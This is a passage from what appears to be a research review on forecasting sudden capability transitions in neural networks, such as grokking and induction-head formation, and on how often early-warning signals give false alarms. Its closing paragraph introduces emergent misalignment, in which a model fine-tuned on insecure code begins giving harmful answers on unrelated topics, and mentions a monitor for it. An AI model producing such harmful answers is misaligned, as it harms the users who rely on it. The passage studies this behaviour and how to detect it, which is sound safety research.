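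Other experiments produce grokking while the norm rises. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha, who found this on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, and Notsawo and colleagues, who used penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones. The solvable model of Gning and Dohmatob shows how it can happen. Its core strength is θ = ε·u·v, where u and v are the two weights on the core input. With no weight decay, ε = 0.01 and equal starting values, test accuracy reaches 95% when θ has grown from 0.01 to 0.83, which requires u and v to each grow from 1 to about 9. The noise weights shrink in the meantime, but they are much smaller. By the model's formulas, the norm of the whole network therefore rises from about 3.3 to 13, so a developer waiting for it to fall would miss the transition.

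### Weight decay and synchronised frequencies

Two more studies found that weight decay affects whether and when a network groks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of 12,000 parameters grokked most often, in 90% of runs, at an intermediate decay of 0.1, and never at 1.0. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the time from memorisation to grokking was again roughly inversely proportional to the decay strength. But changing weight decay alters the weight norm, the curvature and the network's internal structure all together, so these experiments cannot show which of them matters.

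Sivasankar withdrew a causal claim about frequency synchronisation. To test it, Sivasankar had forked runs after the hidden units synchronised and continued the copies with different weight decay. The remaining delay depended on how quickly weight decay removed the memorised solution. Because the experiment never changed synchronisation itself, it could not show that synchronisation causes anything.

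The layer that Sivasankar measured may not be central to the computation. In one network trained on modular addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. A direct test would keep weight decay fixed and add a penalty that stops hidden units from settling on the same frequency.

The forked runs fit a plausible account in which the general solution forms first and weight decay then removes what competes with it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process within single neurons. One frequency comes to dominate each neuron, weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. If so, synchronisation could be a real part of the solution and still give a false alarm. If a developer switched off weight decay after the units had synchronised, the network might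 take far longer to grok, or never do so.

### Curvature and degeneracy

Sharpness is easier to manipulate. An optimiser called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low throughout, and increasing the distance, called the radius, strengthens the effect.

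In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using nine radii and five seeds per setting.

| Training | Runs | Share that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay, no SAM | 20 | 0% |
| SAM only | 180 | 0% |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 200 | 99% |

SAM alone produced by far the flattest networks, and none of them grokked. The networks that did grok were usually sharper. For the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training averaged 0.055 with weight decay and 0.002 with neither weight decay nor SAM. Part of this gap may come from the loss function, because a network without weight decay can keep growing more confident, which shrinks the curvature of cross-entropy. Even so, making a network flat was not enough to make it generalise, so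 low sharpness would have been a false sign of coming generalisation in the SAM-only runs.

SAM did change the timing when combined with weight decay. At the best radius, networks grokked in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone. Each SAM step takes two gradient calculations instead of one, so total computation falls by at most about half. The speed-up grew with the radius up to a point and then shrank, and Harwani found the same pattern on image and text classification. Curvature therefore seems to influence how fast a network leaves the memorising solution, provided that something else is already moving it away.

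Harwani supports this with a small two-layer network whose solutions can be written out exactly. The inputs are d values of +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorising solution uses one hidden unit per training example, while a generalising solution can use four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Harwani proves that both have the same Hessian trace, so this measure of sharpness does not distinguish them, but that the generalising solution has a smaller norm when there are enough examples.

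For these solutions, the LLC, which Harwani does not calculate, is half the number of directions in weight space that affect the loss. With d = 20 and 1,000 training examples, each example constrains one direction in the memorising solution, which gives an LLC of 500. In the generalising solution, each of the four units must give the right answer whatever the other 18 inputs are. That constrains 19 directions per unit, or 76 in all, for an LLC of 38. The LLC separates the two solutions clearly, but the trace does not because their total curvature is the same. The generalising solution has that curvature in far fewer directions, so its top eigenvalue is larger, as it was in Harwani's grokked transformers.

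This is a reason to measure the LLC, but it doesn't show that changing the LLC would move a transition. An experiment like Harwani's would need a way to make a network more or less degenerate without altering its norm or its loss, and no ordinary training setting does that. Adding the LLC estimate to the loss as a penalty would be very slow because each estimate takes so much computation. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a causal link between the LLC and a network's development has not yet been shown.

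## Forecasts made in advance and scored for false alarms

Almost all the leads described so far come from finished training runs, whose transition steps the researchers already knew. A developer watching a live run needs an alarm rule fixed before the run starts, an estimate of when the ability will appear, and some idea of how often the rule gives false alarms. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe tested signals against these requirements, first on grokking and then on induction heads in small language models.

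### Howe's protocol

In this protocol, a forecaster uses the log of a run up to the current step and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the transition gets no credit for lead time, and a run that reaches its transition without an alarm counts as a miss. Howe sets the thresholds and picks the best of several forecasters on one group of runs, then scores the forecasters on another. A forecaster qualifies only if it raises alarms in at most 5% of the runs without a transition.

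These negative runs are of three kinds. Some would have had the transition with more training, so an alarm in one of them may be correct. Some learned a structure that cannot lead to the ability. Howe built the rest so that the ability could not form, for example by training on data without the pattern that the ability exploits.

Howe requires at least five negatives in each group of runs, a rule adopted after a cap checked against a single negative produced a degenerate fit. Five negatives are still too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate, since a signal that raised false alarms in 45% of negatives would raise none in a set of five about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 negatives without an alarm.

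Counting false alarms per run is also stricter than counting them per checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports five false positives, or 2.0% of checkpoints. At that rate, a run with 20 independent readings would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. But all five came before the run's first real crossing of the danger level, so some may have been early warnings.

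Howe also turns each alarm into a range of steps in which the event should fall. Split-conformal calibration measures how far the forecasts missed in a set of calibration runs and makes the range wide enough to cover 90% of such misses. For a blind test, Howe fixes every number and commits it to a personal public code repository rather than an outside registry, then trains new networks and scores them once.

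### Grokking under a changed recipe

The grokking half of the study reuses 466 runs from Howe's earlier work. Some train small transformers on modular arithmetic, and the others train simple networks to classify handwritten digits. In many of them, Howe had intervened in training in ways that changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes one family of these interventions. One-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulled together the internal representations of training examples in the same group. Howe grouped the number pairs by their sum, by their difference, or at random. In other runs, Howe left out the extra term but rescaled the weights at every epoch to match the norm of a run grouped by sum. Each run lasted up to 50,000 epochs.

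| Intervention | Runs | Grokked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Grouped by sum | 30 | 22 |
| Grouped by difference | 15 | 14 |
| Grouped at random | 20 | 0 |
| Norm copied from a same-sum run | 15 | 0 |

The random-group runs make good negatives because they had the same form of extra loss as the runs that grokked, at matching strengths. The last row directly tests forecasting from the weight norm. One same-sum run grokked at epoch 9,800, while its copy, which had the same norm at every epoch, had not grokked by epoch 50,000. If a rule uses only the total norm, any alarm it raises must come at the same epoch in both runs, so it either misses the transition in the first or gives a false alarm in the second.

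The copies may only be slow to grok. The extra loss raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. If the exponential law that Truong and colleagues fitted to networks with a clamped norm held at those values, grokking would come thousands of times later. This extrapolates well beyond the range they tested, but it shows that whether a run counts as a negative can depend on the training budget.

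In the benchmark, the weight norm predicted grokking on ordinary runs. A forecaster that combined several features gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay between fitting the training data and grokking, and raised no alarms in structurally blocked runs. Howe then registered predictions for fresh runs, including some with the norm held at a value new to the forecaster. The median lead was 18,000 steps, compared with a target of 5,200.

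The forecasters did much worse when Howe calibrated them only on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. On handwritten digits, the norm's median lead fell to zero because the interventions held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalise. The combined forecaster also failed, because it had avoided false alarms by checking features such as the norm, which the interventions had changed.

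A probe of the network's representations kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the same change, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones. Howe got the best result by combining this probe with a requirement that the norm be in a range where grokking is possible. The range came from earlier experiments and was not fitted to the benchmark. This rule had a median lead of 12,400 steps, 53% of the delay, and missed no runs. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not work on digits, and vice versa.

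On the arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% limit, because any threshold low enough to give warning in the successful runs also set off alarms in the blocked runs that had built the internal structure of a solution.

In the result most relevant to geometric signals, Howe tested a probe that used the network's spectrum and needed no labelled examples. It had a lead of 34,200 steps on validation runs but failed a confirmation test registered in advance, raising false alarms on new structurally blocked runs. A run-by-run check showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention. An intervention can change both a network's spectrum and its grokking time, so a probe that detects treated runs can seem to forecast grokking.

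Changes to the training recipe after an alarm can affect whether and when grokking follows. Golwala set the thresholds in advance using a single seed, then changed the learning rate or the weight decay for 500 steps whenever the class-separation ratio triggered an alarm. For each of three seeds, the alarm came at the same step whichever change followed. Grokking came 100 to 600 steps after the alarm with a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay, and 10,100 to 13,900 steps after it when weight decay was cut tenfold. Cutting the learning rate tenfold prevented grokking in two of the three runs. A scheduled cut in the learning rate could therefore make an otherwise correct alarm false.

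### Induction heads in thirty seeds

In the language-model half of the study, Howe trained networks on a synthetic language in which the odds of each token depend mostly on the one before it, and some passages repeat earlier ones. The distance between repeats varies, because a network could otherwise copy by position without forming induction heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same recipe but different random seeds. Ten more were trained on the same language without repetition, so induction would not have improved their predictions. Another five had only one layer, which makes induction heads impossible.

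The event was the first step at which a network's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats means the correct token gets about 7.4 times the probability. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer scored 0.10.

The thirty events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, the previous-token alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the event. The rank correlation between alarm and event steps was 0.977, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.995. A threshold on the training loss, which Howe set to the best value in hindsight, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

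None of the 15 negatives raised an alarm. In the ten networks that saw no repetition, the previous-token score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061. Previous-token heads did not form in these networks because a network can predict this language from the current token alone. Howe had expected the heads to form even without repetition and to cause false alarms.

Two simple baselines help in judging the 975-step lead. An alarm that always went off at step 5,000 would have led every event by 650 to 2,400 steps, which is more than 975 steps in most runs. It would also have gone off in every negative run, and without those runs we could not tell that it is worthless. A constant forecast of step 6,525 would have missed the event by at most 875 steps. The previous-token rule gives a narrower range. When Howe calibrated it on 15 seeds, its ranges were about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all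 15 of the other seeds.

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on networks it had not been fitted to. The forecast window for the event was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Test | What changed | Events inside the forecast range | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First blind test | wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | a different synthetic language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

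These forecasts succeeded, and no other study described here has passed a comparable test. But the previous-token score measures an attention pattern whose role researchers already knew, not a general geometric property. Howe chose it because induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Supporters of the LLC or sharpness hope to predict abilities whose mechanisms nobody has worked out, and Howe's result does not show whether those measures can do so. Howe names the need for a known precursor as the first obstacle to using the method on frontier models.

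### A language built to cause false alarms

The first language was an easy test for the alarm because previous-token heads were useful only to networks that were learning induction. Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the odds of the next token also depend on the previous token, so previous-token heads are useful whether or not a network can learn induction. Two earlier attempts at a trap language had failed, one because the networks could not learn the language and the other because it was so rich that they did not learn induction in the time allowed.

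Howe correctly predicted that the alarm would fail. In ten runs where induction could not form, the previous-token score crossed 0.10 every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. A behavioural signal, an early and partial rise in the network's ability to copy, also gave a brief false alarm on its own in two of ten runs. Howe had decided in advance to test a joint rule that raised an alarm only if both signals crossed their thresholds at the same evaluation. This rule gave no false alarms in the trap language or in the ten no-repetition runs of the first language. In the ten trap-language runs where induction did form, it ordered the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

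The joint rule gives less independent warning than these numbers suggest, because half of it is a weak form of the ability it is meant to forecast. In the trap language, the previous-token score probably crosses its threshold early in most runs, and the alarm goes off only when the network starts copying. If so, most of the 1,900 steps is the time between weak and strong copying, much as a logistic curve crosses a low threshold before a high one. A developer who measured copying directly and required a sustained rise might do nearly as well, but Howe does not report that comparison. The first language suggests that the previous-token score does add something, since the early behavioural rise there was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the event (rank correlation −0.03).

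Across both languages, Howe counts 33 negatives and no false alarms from the joint rule. By the same calculation as before, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 9% on runs like these. At 9% per ability, a monitor watching dozens of abilities at once would still raise many false alarms.

### From a fixed gap to a fraction

The frozen rule used a fixed gap of about 975 steps between the alarm and the event. Howe tested whether the gap was constant by changing the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The rule had passed the two blind tests because neither changed how fast the networks learned.

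The ratio between the two steps was much more stable. Over 80 runs, covering both languages and every configuration, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event. The lowest value was 73.9% and the highest 89.8%. Inverting these gives a forecast that works at any speed:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step

For example, after an alarm at step 10,000, the event is expected around step 11,900, with a range of 11,100 to 13,600. Howe had found this ratio after looking at the data, so it needed a new test. Howe fixed the range and then trained five networks at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and the new negatives raised no alarms.

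The ratio rule is more flexible than the fixed gap but less precise. In the original thirty runs, the alarm came at about step 5,500, so the rule would place the event between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. That range is almost 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed gap and 1,750 for the full spread of events. For a familiar recipe, a developer would therefore learn little more from the ratio rule than from previous runs. The rule is useful when a new recipe changes the speed of training and nobody yet knows when the event will come.

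It is unclear why the ratio is about 84%. The ratio would stay constant if a slower recipe stretched every part of development equally, but that wouldn't explain its value. The value depends partly on the threshold, so a lower threshold would give an earlier alarm, though 0.05 would have produced a false alarm on at least one of the no-repetition networks. Howe hypothesizes that induction competes with other things the network can learn for the same gradient updates. There is no evidence yet on whether the ratio holds for other abilities or larger networks. Howe's sweeps of public checkpoints can show the order of the two changes but can't provide a forecast for each run.

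### Other forecasts of grokking

The idea of forecasting grokking from early training predates Howe's protocol. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured the strength of oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps of each run. A map of these strengths resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

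Their reasoning links the oscillations to sharpness. If training follows the gradient continuously, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient G, and the second derivative of the loss over time is

2 · Σ λᵢ · (G · vᵢ)²

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and vᵢ their directions. How fast the descent changes therefore depends on the curvature along the gradient. Real training takes steps of finite size, and with plain gradient descent, a step of size η in a direction of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The weights overshoot when ηλ is above 1 and move further away each time when it is above 2. Oscillation early in training is thus a rough sign of high sharpness relative to the learning rate, and recording it takes no extra computation.

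Notsawo and colleagues aimed to predict whether a run would grok, not when, and they give no lead time or false-alarm rate for the oscillations they used as a signal. They compared runs with different learning rates and weight decay, so the oscillations may reflect settings that the developer already knows. Their rule for deciding when a run has failed deserves wider use. They fitted a curve for the expected grokking step at each amount of training data, and trained for 1,000 steps beyond it before counting a run as a failure. They also found that the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues were disturbed during "slingshots", cycles in which training becomes unstable and then settles again. None of the studies described here scored those disturbances as an alarm.

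Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, do forecast a time. They measure how evenly a network's internal activations spread over the available directions, on a scale from 0 (all along one direction) to 1 (perfectly even). In ten transformers learning addition modulo 97, this spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking. They fitted a formula for the time left, where H is the current entropy:

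steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

They then tested it by fitting on nine seeds and forecasting the tenth. They report an average error of 3.2% and a warning of about 12,000 steps, but both make the method look better than it is. The 3.2% is the error one step before grokking, when any forecast of "very soon" is nearly right. The warning starts at the first step where the forecast comes within 20% of the true value, and a developer cannot identify that step without already knowing the true value.

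The formula also gives little information early in training. At an entropy of 0.78, it predicts 13,300 more steps until grokking, which is close to the average grokking step of 14,360. In a replication with five seeds, grokking occurred between steps 9,200 and 26,500. Truong and colleagues put the uncertainty of an individual forecast at about ±6,000 steps. The seven predictors they compare do not include the number of steps already trained, which is the obvious baseline for predicting the steps remaining.

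The entropy also gives false alarms. When Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, its entropy collapsed but it never grokked. They conclude that the collapse is necessary but not sufficient for grokking in their setting. Their evidence that the collapse comes first is also less clear than it looks. They report that the entropy falls below 0.609 an average of 1,020 steps before grokking, but 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step itself, where individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In the runs at the upper end, the entropy was still above 0.609 at that step. The 1,020 steps come from a different alarm, which is triggered when the entropy falls by more than 0.05 over five readings.

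In *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (2026), Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer propose another spectral warning, based on reduced density matrices, which physicists use to summarise correlations within a larger system, and on heat capacity, which often peaks at a physical phase transition. According to Howe, they derive the indicators in four settings with transitions but report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with simpler signals. The indicators might work well, but a developer could not tell from these results how much warning to expect.

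Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report lead times and false alarms together, which shows how weak their evidence is. Their main rule, based on the error of a linear model of the network's confidence, caught four of five grokking runs and gave false alarms in six of twelve others. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99.5%, and the false-alarm rate from 21% to 79%. The median lead is 1,068 steps, but including alarms that came after grokking reduces it to 574, with an interval that extends below zero. The alarm needs data from two consecutive 500-step windows, so a lead counted from the start of the first window would give almost no usable warning.

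Wang and colleagues also compared their signal with the weight norm. When they scored each run by its highest value, the norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.41 for their signal. But when they set the norm's threshold on one group of seeds and applied it to another, it gave no alarms, while their signal caught three of four grokking runs with a median lead of 274 steps. The norm's high score probably reflects the training recipe, since the runs that grokked in their sweep of weight decay were those with a decay of at least 1, and a developer knows the decay before training starts. They also tried halving the learning rate when the alarm went off. This did not reliably speed up grokking, and it prevented grokking in one of ten runs.

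### The missing test of geometric signals

No published study appears to have scored the LLC or sharpness under a protocol like Howe's, and the studies of trajectory turns described earlier report no false-alarm rate either. Verma's comparison of the LLC with attention entropy covers 11 checkpoints of a single run and includes no forecast. An experiment that scores LLC or sharpness forecasts for false alarms would be simple to set up, and Howe's synthetic languages are a good place for it.

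A researcher could train 30 two-layer networks that differ only in their random seeds, and 60 networks in which induction cannot form. Of the 60, 20 would train on data without repetition, 20 would have one layer, and 20 would train on the trap language without repetition. If there were no alarms in these 60 networks, the overall false-alarm rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence, but the upper limit for each group of 20 would be 14%. The one-layer networks would be a hard test for the LLC, because Hoogland and colleagues saw it fall in a one-layer language model much as it did before induction heads formed in the two-layer one.

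At each checkpoint, the researcher would compute the LLC, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the weight norm. The axes for the output trajectory should come from a separate set of earlier runs, so that no later data enter the calculation. Each signal also needs an alarm rule that uses only data up to the current checkpoint. For the LLC, the researcher could raise an alarm when it falls a set amount below its highest value so far and the next checkpoint confirms the fall. For the trajectory, the trigger could be a sharp bend that persists for several checkpoints, with that delay subtracted from the lead time. The researcher would choose the thresholds and sampler settings on half of the runs and freeze them before scoring the rest.

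The comparison should include three simple rules: a threshold on the loss, an alarm at a fixed step and the previous-token score. A geometric signal that cannot beat the first two has no practical use here. The previous-token score would show how much warning is possible when the mechanism is known. The researcher should then repeat the test, without refitting anything, at half the learning rate and with the weight norm held fixed, because most of Howe's forecasters failed under this kind of change.

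Estimating the LLC takes the most computation. Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 sampler steps per checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 7,000, that is 280,000 sampler steps per run, 40 times the number of training steps. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a lighter setup for grokking. It estimates the LLC at 100 checkpoints of a small network learning addition modulo 53, with two chains of 500 samples each. That is 100,000 samples for a run of 25,000 training steps, or four times the number of training steps. The paper covers a single seed, and its sampler settings came from a search over 25 combinations, but the network has only a few thousand parameters, so a hundred runs would be feasible. Howe's random-group interventions could supply the negative cases for measuring false alarms.

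The last stage should test the same alarm rule, without refitting, on a second ability that has a different mechanism. Geometric signals are appealing because they require no knowledge of how an ability works, and a rule that had to be refitted for every new ability would lose that advantage. Refitting also requires examples of the transition, which a developer waiting for a new ability does not have.

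## Larger language models and early warning of new capabilities

Howe could train thirty networks with one recipe because each had only two layers. Nobody repeats a billion-parameter run thirty times, so the evidence on larger language models comes mostly from public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Two non-profits, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. EleutherAI's Pythia models have 154 checkpoints each, and the Allen Institute has a similar series, OLMo. Each recipe usually has only one run, often with wide gaps between checkpoints.

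### Induction heads in Pythia and OLMo

Howe tested five Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. As in the two-layer experiments, the alarm was a previous-token score of 0.10 and the event was an advantage of 2 nats on the repeated tokens. Howe then applied the same thresholds to OLMo and its successor OLMo-2. The table shows a checkpoint from each family at which the alarm had gone off but the event had not yet happened.

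| Models | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Event at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

In Pythia, the induction score rose from 0.019 to 0.93 between one checkpoint and the next, and the copy advantage reached 9.7 nats. Previous-token heads came first in all three families, so the order that Howe found in synthetic languages also holds for ordinary text. How long before induction they appeared is much less certain. In OLMo-2, for example, induction could have appeared anywhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

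Howe measured no weight-space signal in these models. All five Pythia models changed at the same token count, so the sweeps also cannot show whether an early alarm predicts an early event, and an alarm at a fixed step would have worked as well.

### Predicting the date from the recipe

The five Pythia models share a batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and a context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that these two settings largely determine when induction heads form. They trained small models with batch sizes from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048, and added public Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. With batch size B and context length C, their formula is

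step of emergence ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size makes induction appear after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and repeating six configurations with three seeds gave similar timings.

The formula can be far off in a single case, even though the correlation holds over such a wide range of settings. Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula predicts that induction starts at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. But Howe found an induction score of only 0.019 at step 512, so the prediction was at least 100 steps early.

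OLMo is a harder case. Aoyama and colleagues left it out because they believed the transition probably came before its first public checkpoint, which they put at 4 billion tokens. But at 8 billion tokens, OLMo was still below the threshold on Howe's copying test. OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model sees as many tokens per step as Pythia. If its batch size and context length are also the same, the formula predicts a transition at 0.8 billion tokens, at most a tenth of the count Howe's test indicates. Part of the gap arises because the formula predicts the first rise in a head's attention pattern, while Howe's criterion requires strong copying.

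The formula gives a forecast before training starts, earlier than any signal from inside the network could. It does not use a weight-space signal, and it predicts the same time for every seed. Fitting it required many runs in which induction had already formed, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has seen before.

### Circuit formation in three larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed individual attention heads through three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks ("experts"), so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. The signal is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions over which a head's output spreads when the model reads 2,000 test sequences:

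participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the sum of squared singular values. The ratio is 1 if a head always writes along one direction, and k if it writes equally along k directions. Xu compared this ratio with induction selectivity, the attention a head pays to the token an induction head should look at, relative to other tokens. A selectivity of 50 counts as the event. The table follows the head that became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head.

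| Tokens seen | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

In Pythia 1B, the participation ratio jumped at 0.54 billion tokens and the event was first seen at 6.3 billion. The true lead may be shorter than this gap of almost 6 billion tokens, because Xu sampled no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, and the smaller Pythia models had already changed by the 2.1 billion mark. If Pythia 1B also changed at that point, the lead was about 1.6 billion tokens. The ratio also halved before the event, so a rule based on a sustained rise would have given a later warning.

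Xu reports the same order for all ten final induction heads sampled across the three models, with leads of one or two checkpoints, but Xu already knew the eventual role of these heads. The participation ratio also rises in heads that become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. It was also high in general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so a developer ranking heads by this signal would have found many others ahead of the induction heads. In OLMo, at least three strong induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens, while the share of heads acting as attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion. The participation ratio rose before both changes and could not be used to distinguish them.

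The event is again hard to date. In OLMo 1B, Xu's test identified one of the three final induction heads at 2 billion tokens and two at 10 billion, so the formula's date may have been closer to when the first head appeared than to when the ability did. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both, so an alarm fitted to particular heads could stop working as other heads replaced them.

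Xu computed the participation ratio from activations, but also measured a weight-space quantity, the spectrum of each head's output matrix. Across 640 heads, those whose matrices had a more even spectrum tended to have higher participation ratios, but the correlation was only 0.32. No spectral measure had a correlation with induction selectivity above 0.29 in absolute value. Xu did not test whether the weight spectrum changed before induction appeared.

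### Weight-space signals in larger models

For the weight-space side of the question, Xu refers to a companion paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026). There, Xu records how the weights change between checkpoints 200 steps apart, groups several successive changes into a window, and finds the main directions of movement. Xu then ranks these directions by strength and computes the ratio between the two neighbours where strength drops most. A high ratio means a few consistent directions stand out from random jitter.

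Whether this signal changed before or after the validation loss (the loss on text not used for training) depended on the window length. The table gives the signal's lead in checkpoints, so a negative number means the loss changed first.

| Window, in checkpoints | Model with 51 million parameters | Model with 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | −2 | not given |
| 20 | +1 | 0 |
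| 25 | +4 | not given |
| 30 | not given | +2 |

Xu explains that longer windows cover more of the training history. But a window that contains only past data should respond later as it gets longer, not earlier. Xu labels each window by its first update. If the lead times use the same label, a 20-checkpoint window includes almost 4,000 steps of training after the labeled update, which could create the lead by itself.

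Other choices also relied on hindsight. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu chose the ratio between the third and fourth directions because it followed the loss most closely over the whole run. The ratio that mattered in the smaller model had the weakest link to the loss in the larger one, so a developer would not have known in advance which ratio to watch.

Neither model suddenly gained an ability in these tests. The clearest event was Xu's switch from one text dataset to another at step 17,800, which the signal detected 200 to 400 steps later.

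*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* comes closest to testing the geometric signals directly on a model of this size. It covers all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B and all 144 of the model's components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks). The task is bracket matching, which means choosing the correct closing bracket. The paper identifies the components the model uses for this task by removing components and measuring the damage. It then measures how sharply the model's predictions change when a component's weights move, using the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a relative of the Hessian trace.

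Changes in this trace between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in the component's effect on bracket matching, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. An LLC-like count of tightly constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of components already in the circuit. The comparison uses changes over the same interval, so it does not show whether the geometry changed first. Bracket matching also improved gradually, reaching only 59.5% accuracy by the end of training, so there was no abrupt transition to anticipate.

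### Delayed generalisation in a mixture-of-experts model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking at ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. Most text appears only once in pretraining, so they could not use the usual definition of memorisation and instead counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They paired groups of training passages with similar benchmark questions. In each of the four mathematics pairs they plot, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had flattened, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later.

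Two signals describe each passage's route through the model, meaning the sequence of experts that process it. One is the edit distance between routes, the number of changes needed to turn one route into another. The other measures how smoothly a route passes from layer to layer. After memorisation, routes became more alike and smoother while the training loss barely changed. Both signals had absolute correlations above 0.92 with benchmark accuracy in all four subject areas, whereas the correlation between training loss and benchmark accuracy in mathematics was −0.04.

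Li and colleagues computed these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations are evidence that the signals track the improvement, not that they come before it. There were also very few checkpoints. The rank correlation of 0.9487 for mathematics is the highest possible for four checkpoints when two of them tie, so it probably rests on four. The checkpoints were about 120,000 steps apart, a tenth of the run, so a shorter lead would have been hard to see. Identifying the memorised passages also requires the final checkpoint, which a developer does not have during training.

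The routes are a property of how the model processes text. Li and colleagues did not measure the LLC, sharpness or the weight norm, so the study provides no evidence on whether weight-space geometry changes before a transition.

### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the transition with the clearest safety relevance. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues studied it in 2025 using a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a single learned direction to one layer. They found that this direction rotated as the model's behaviour changed sharply.

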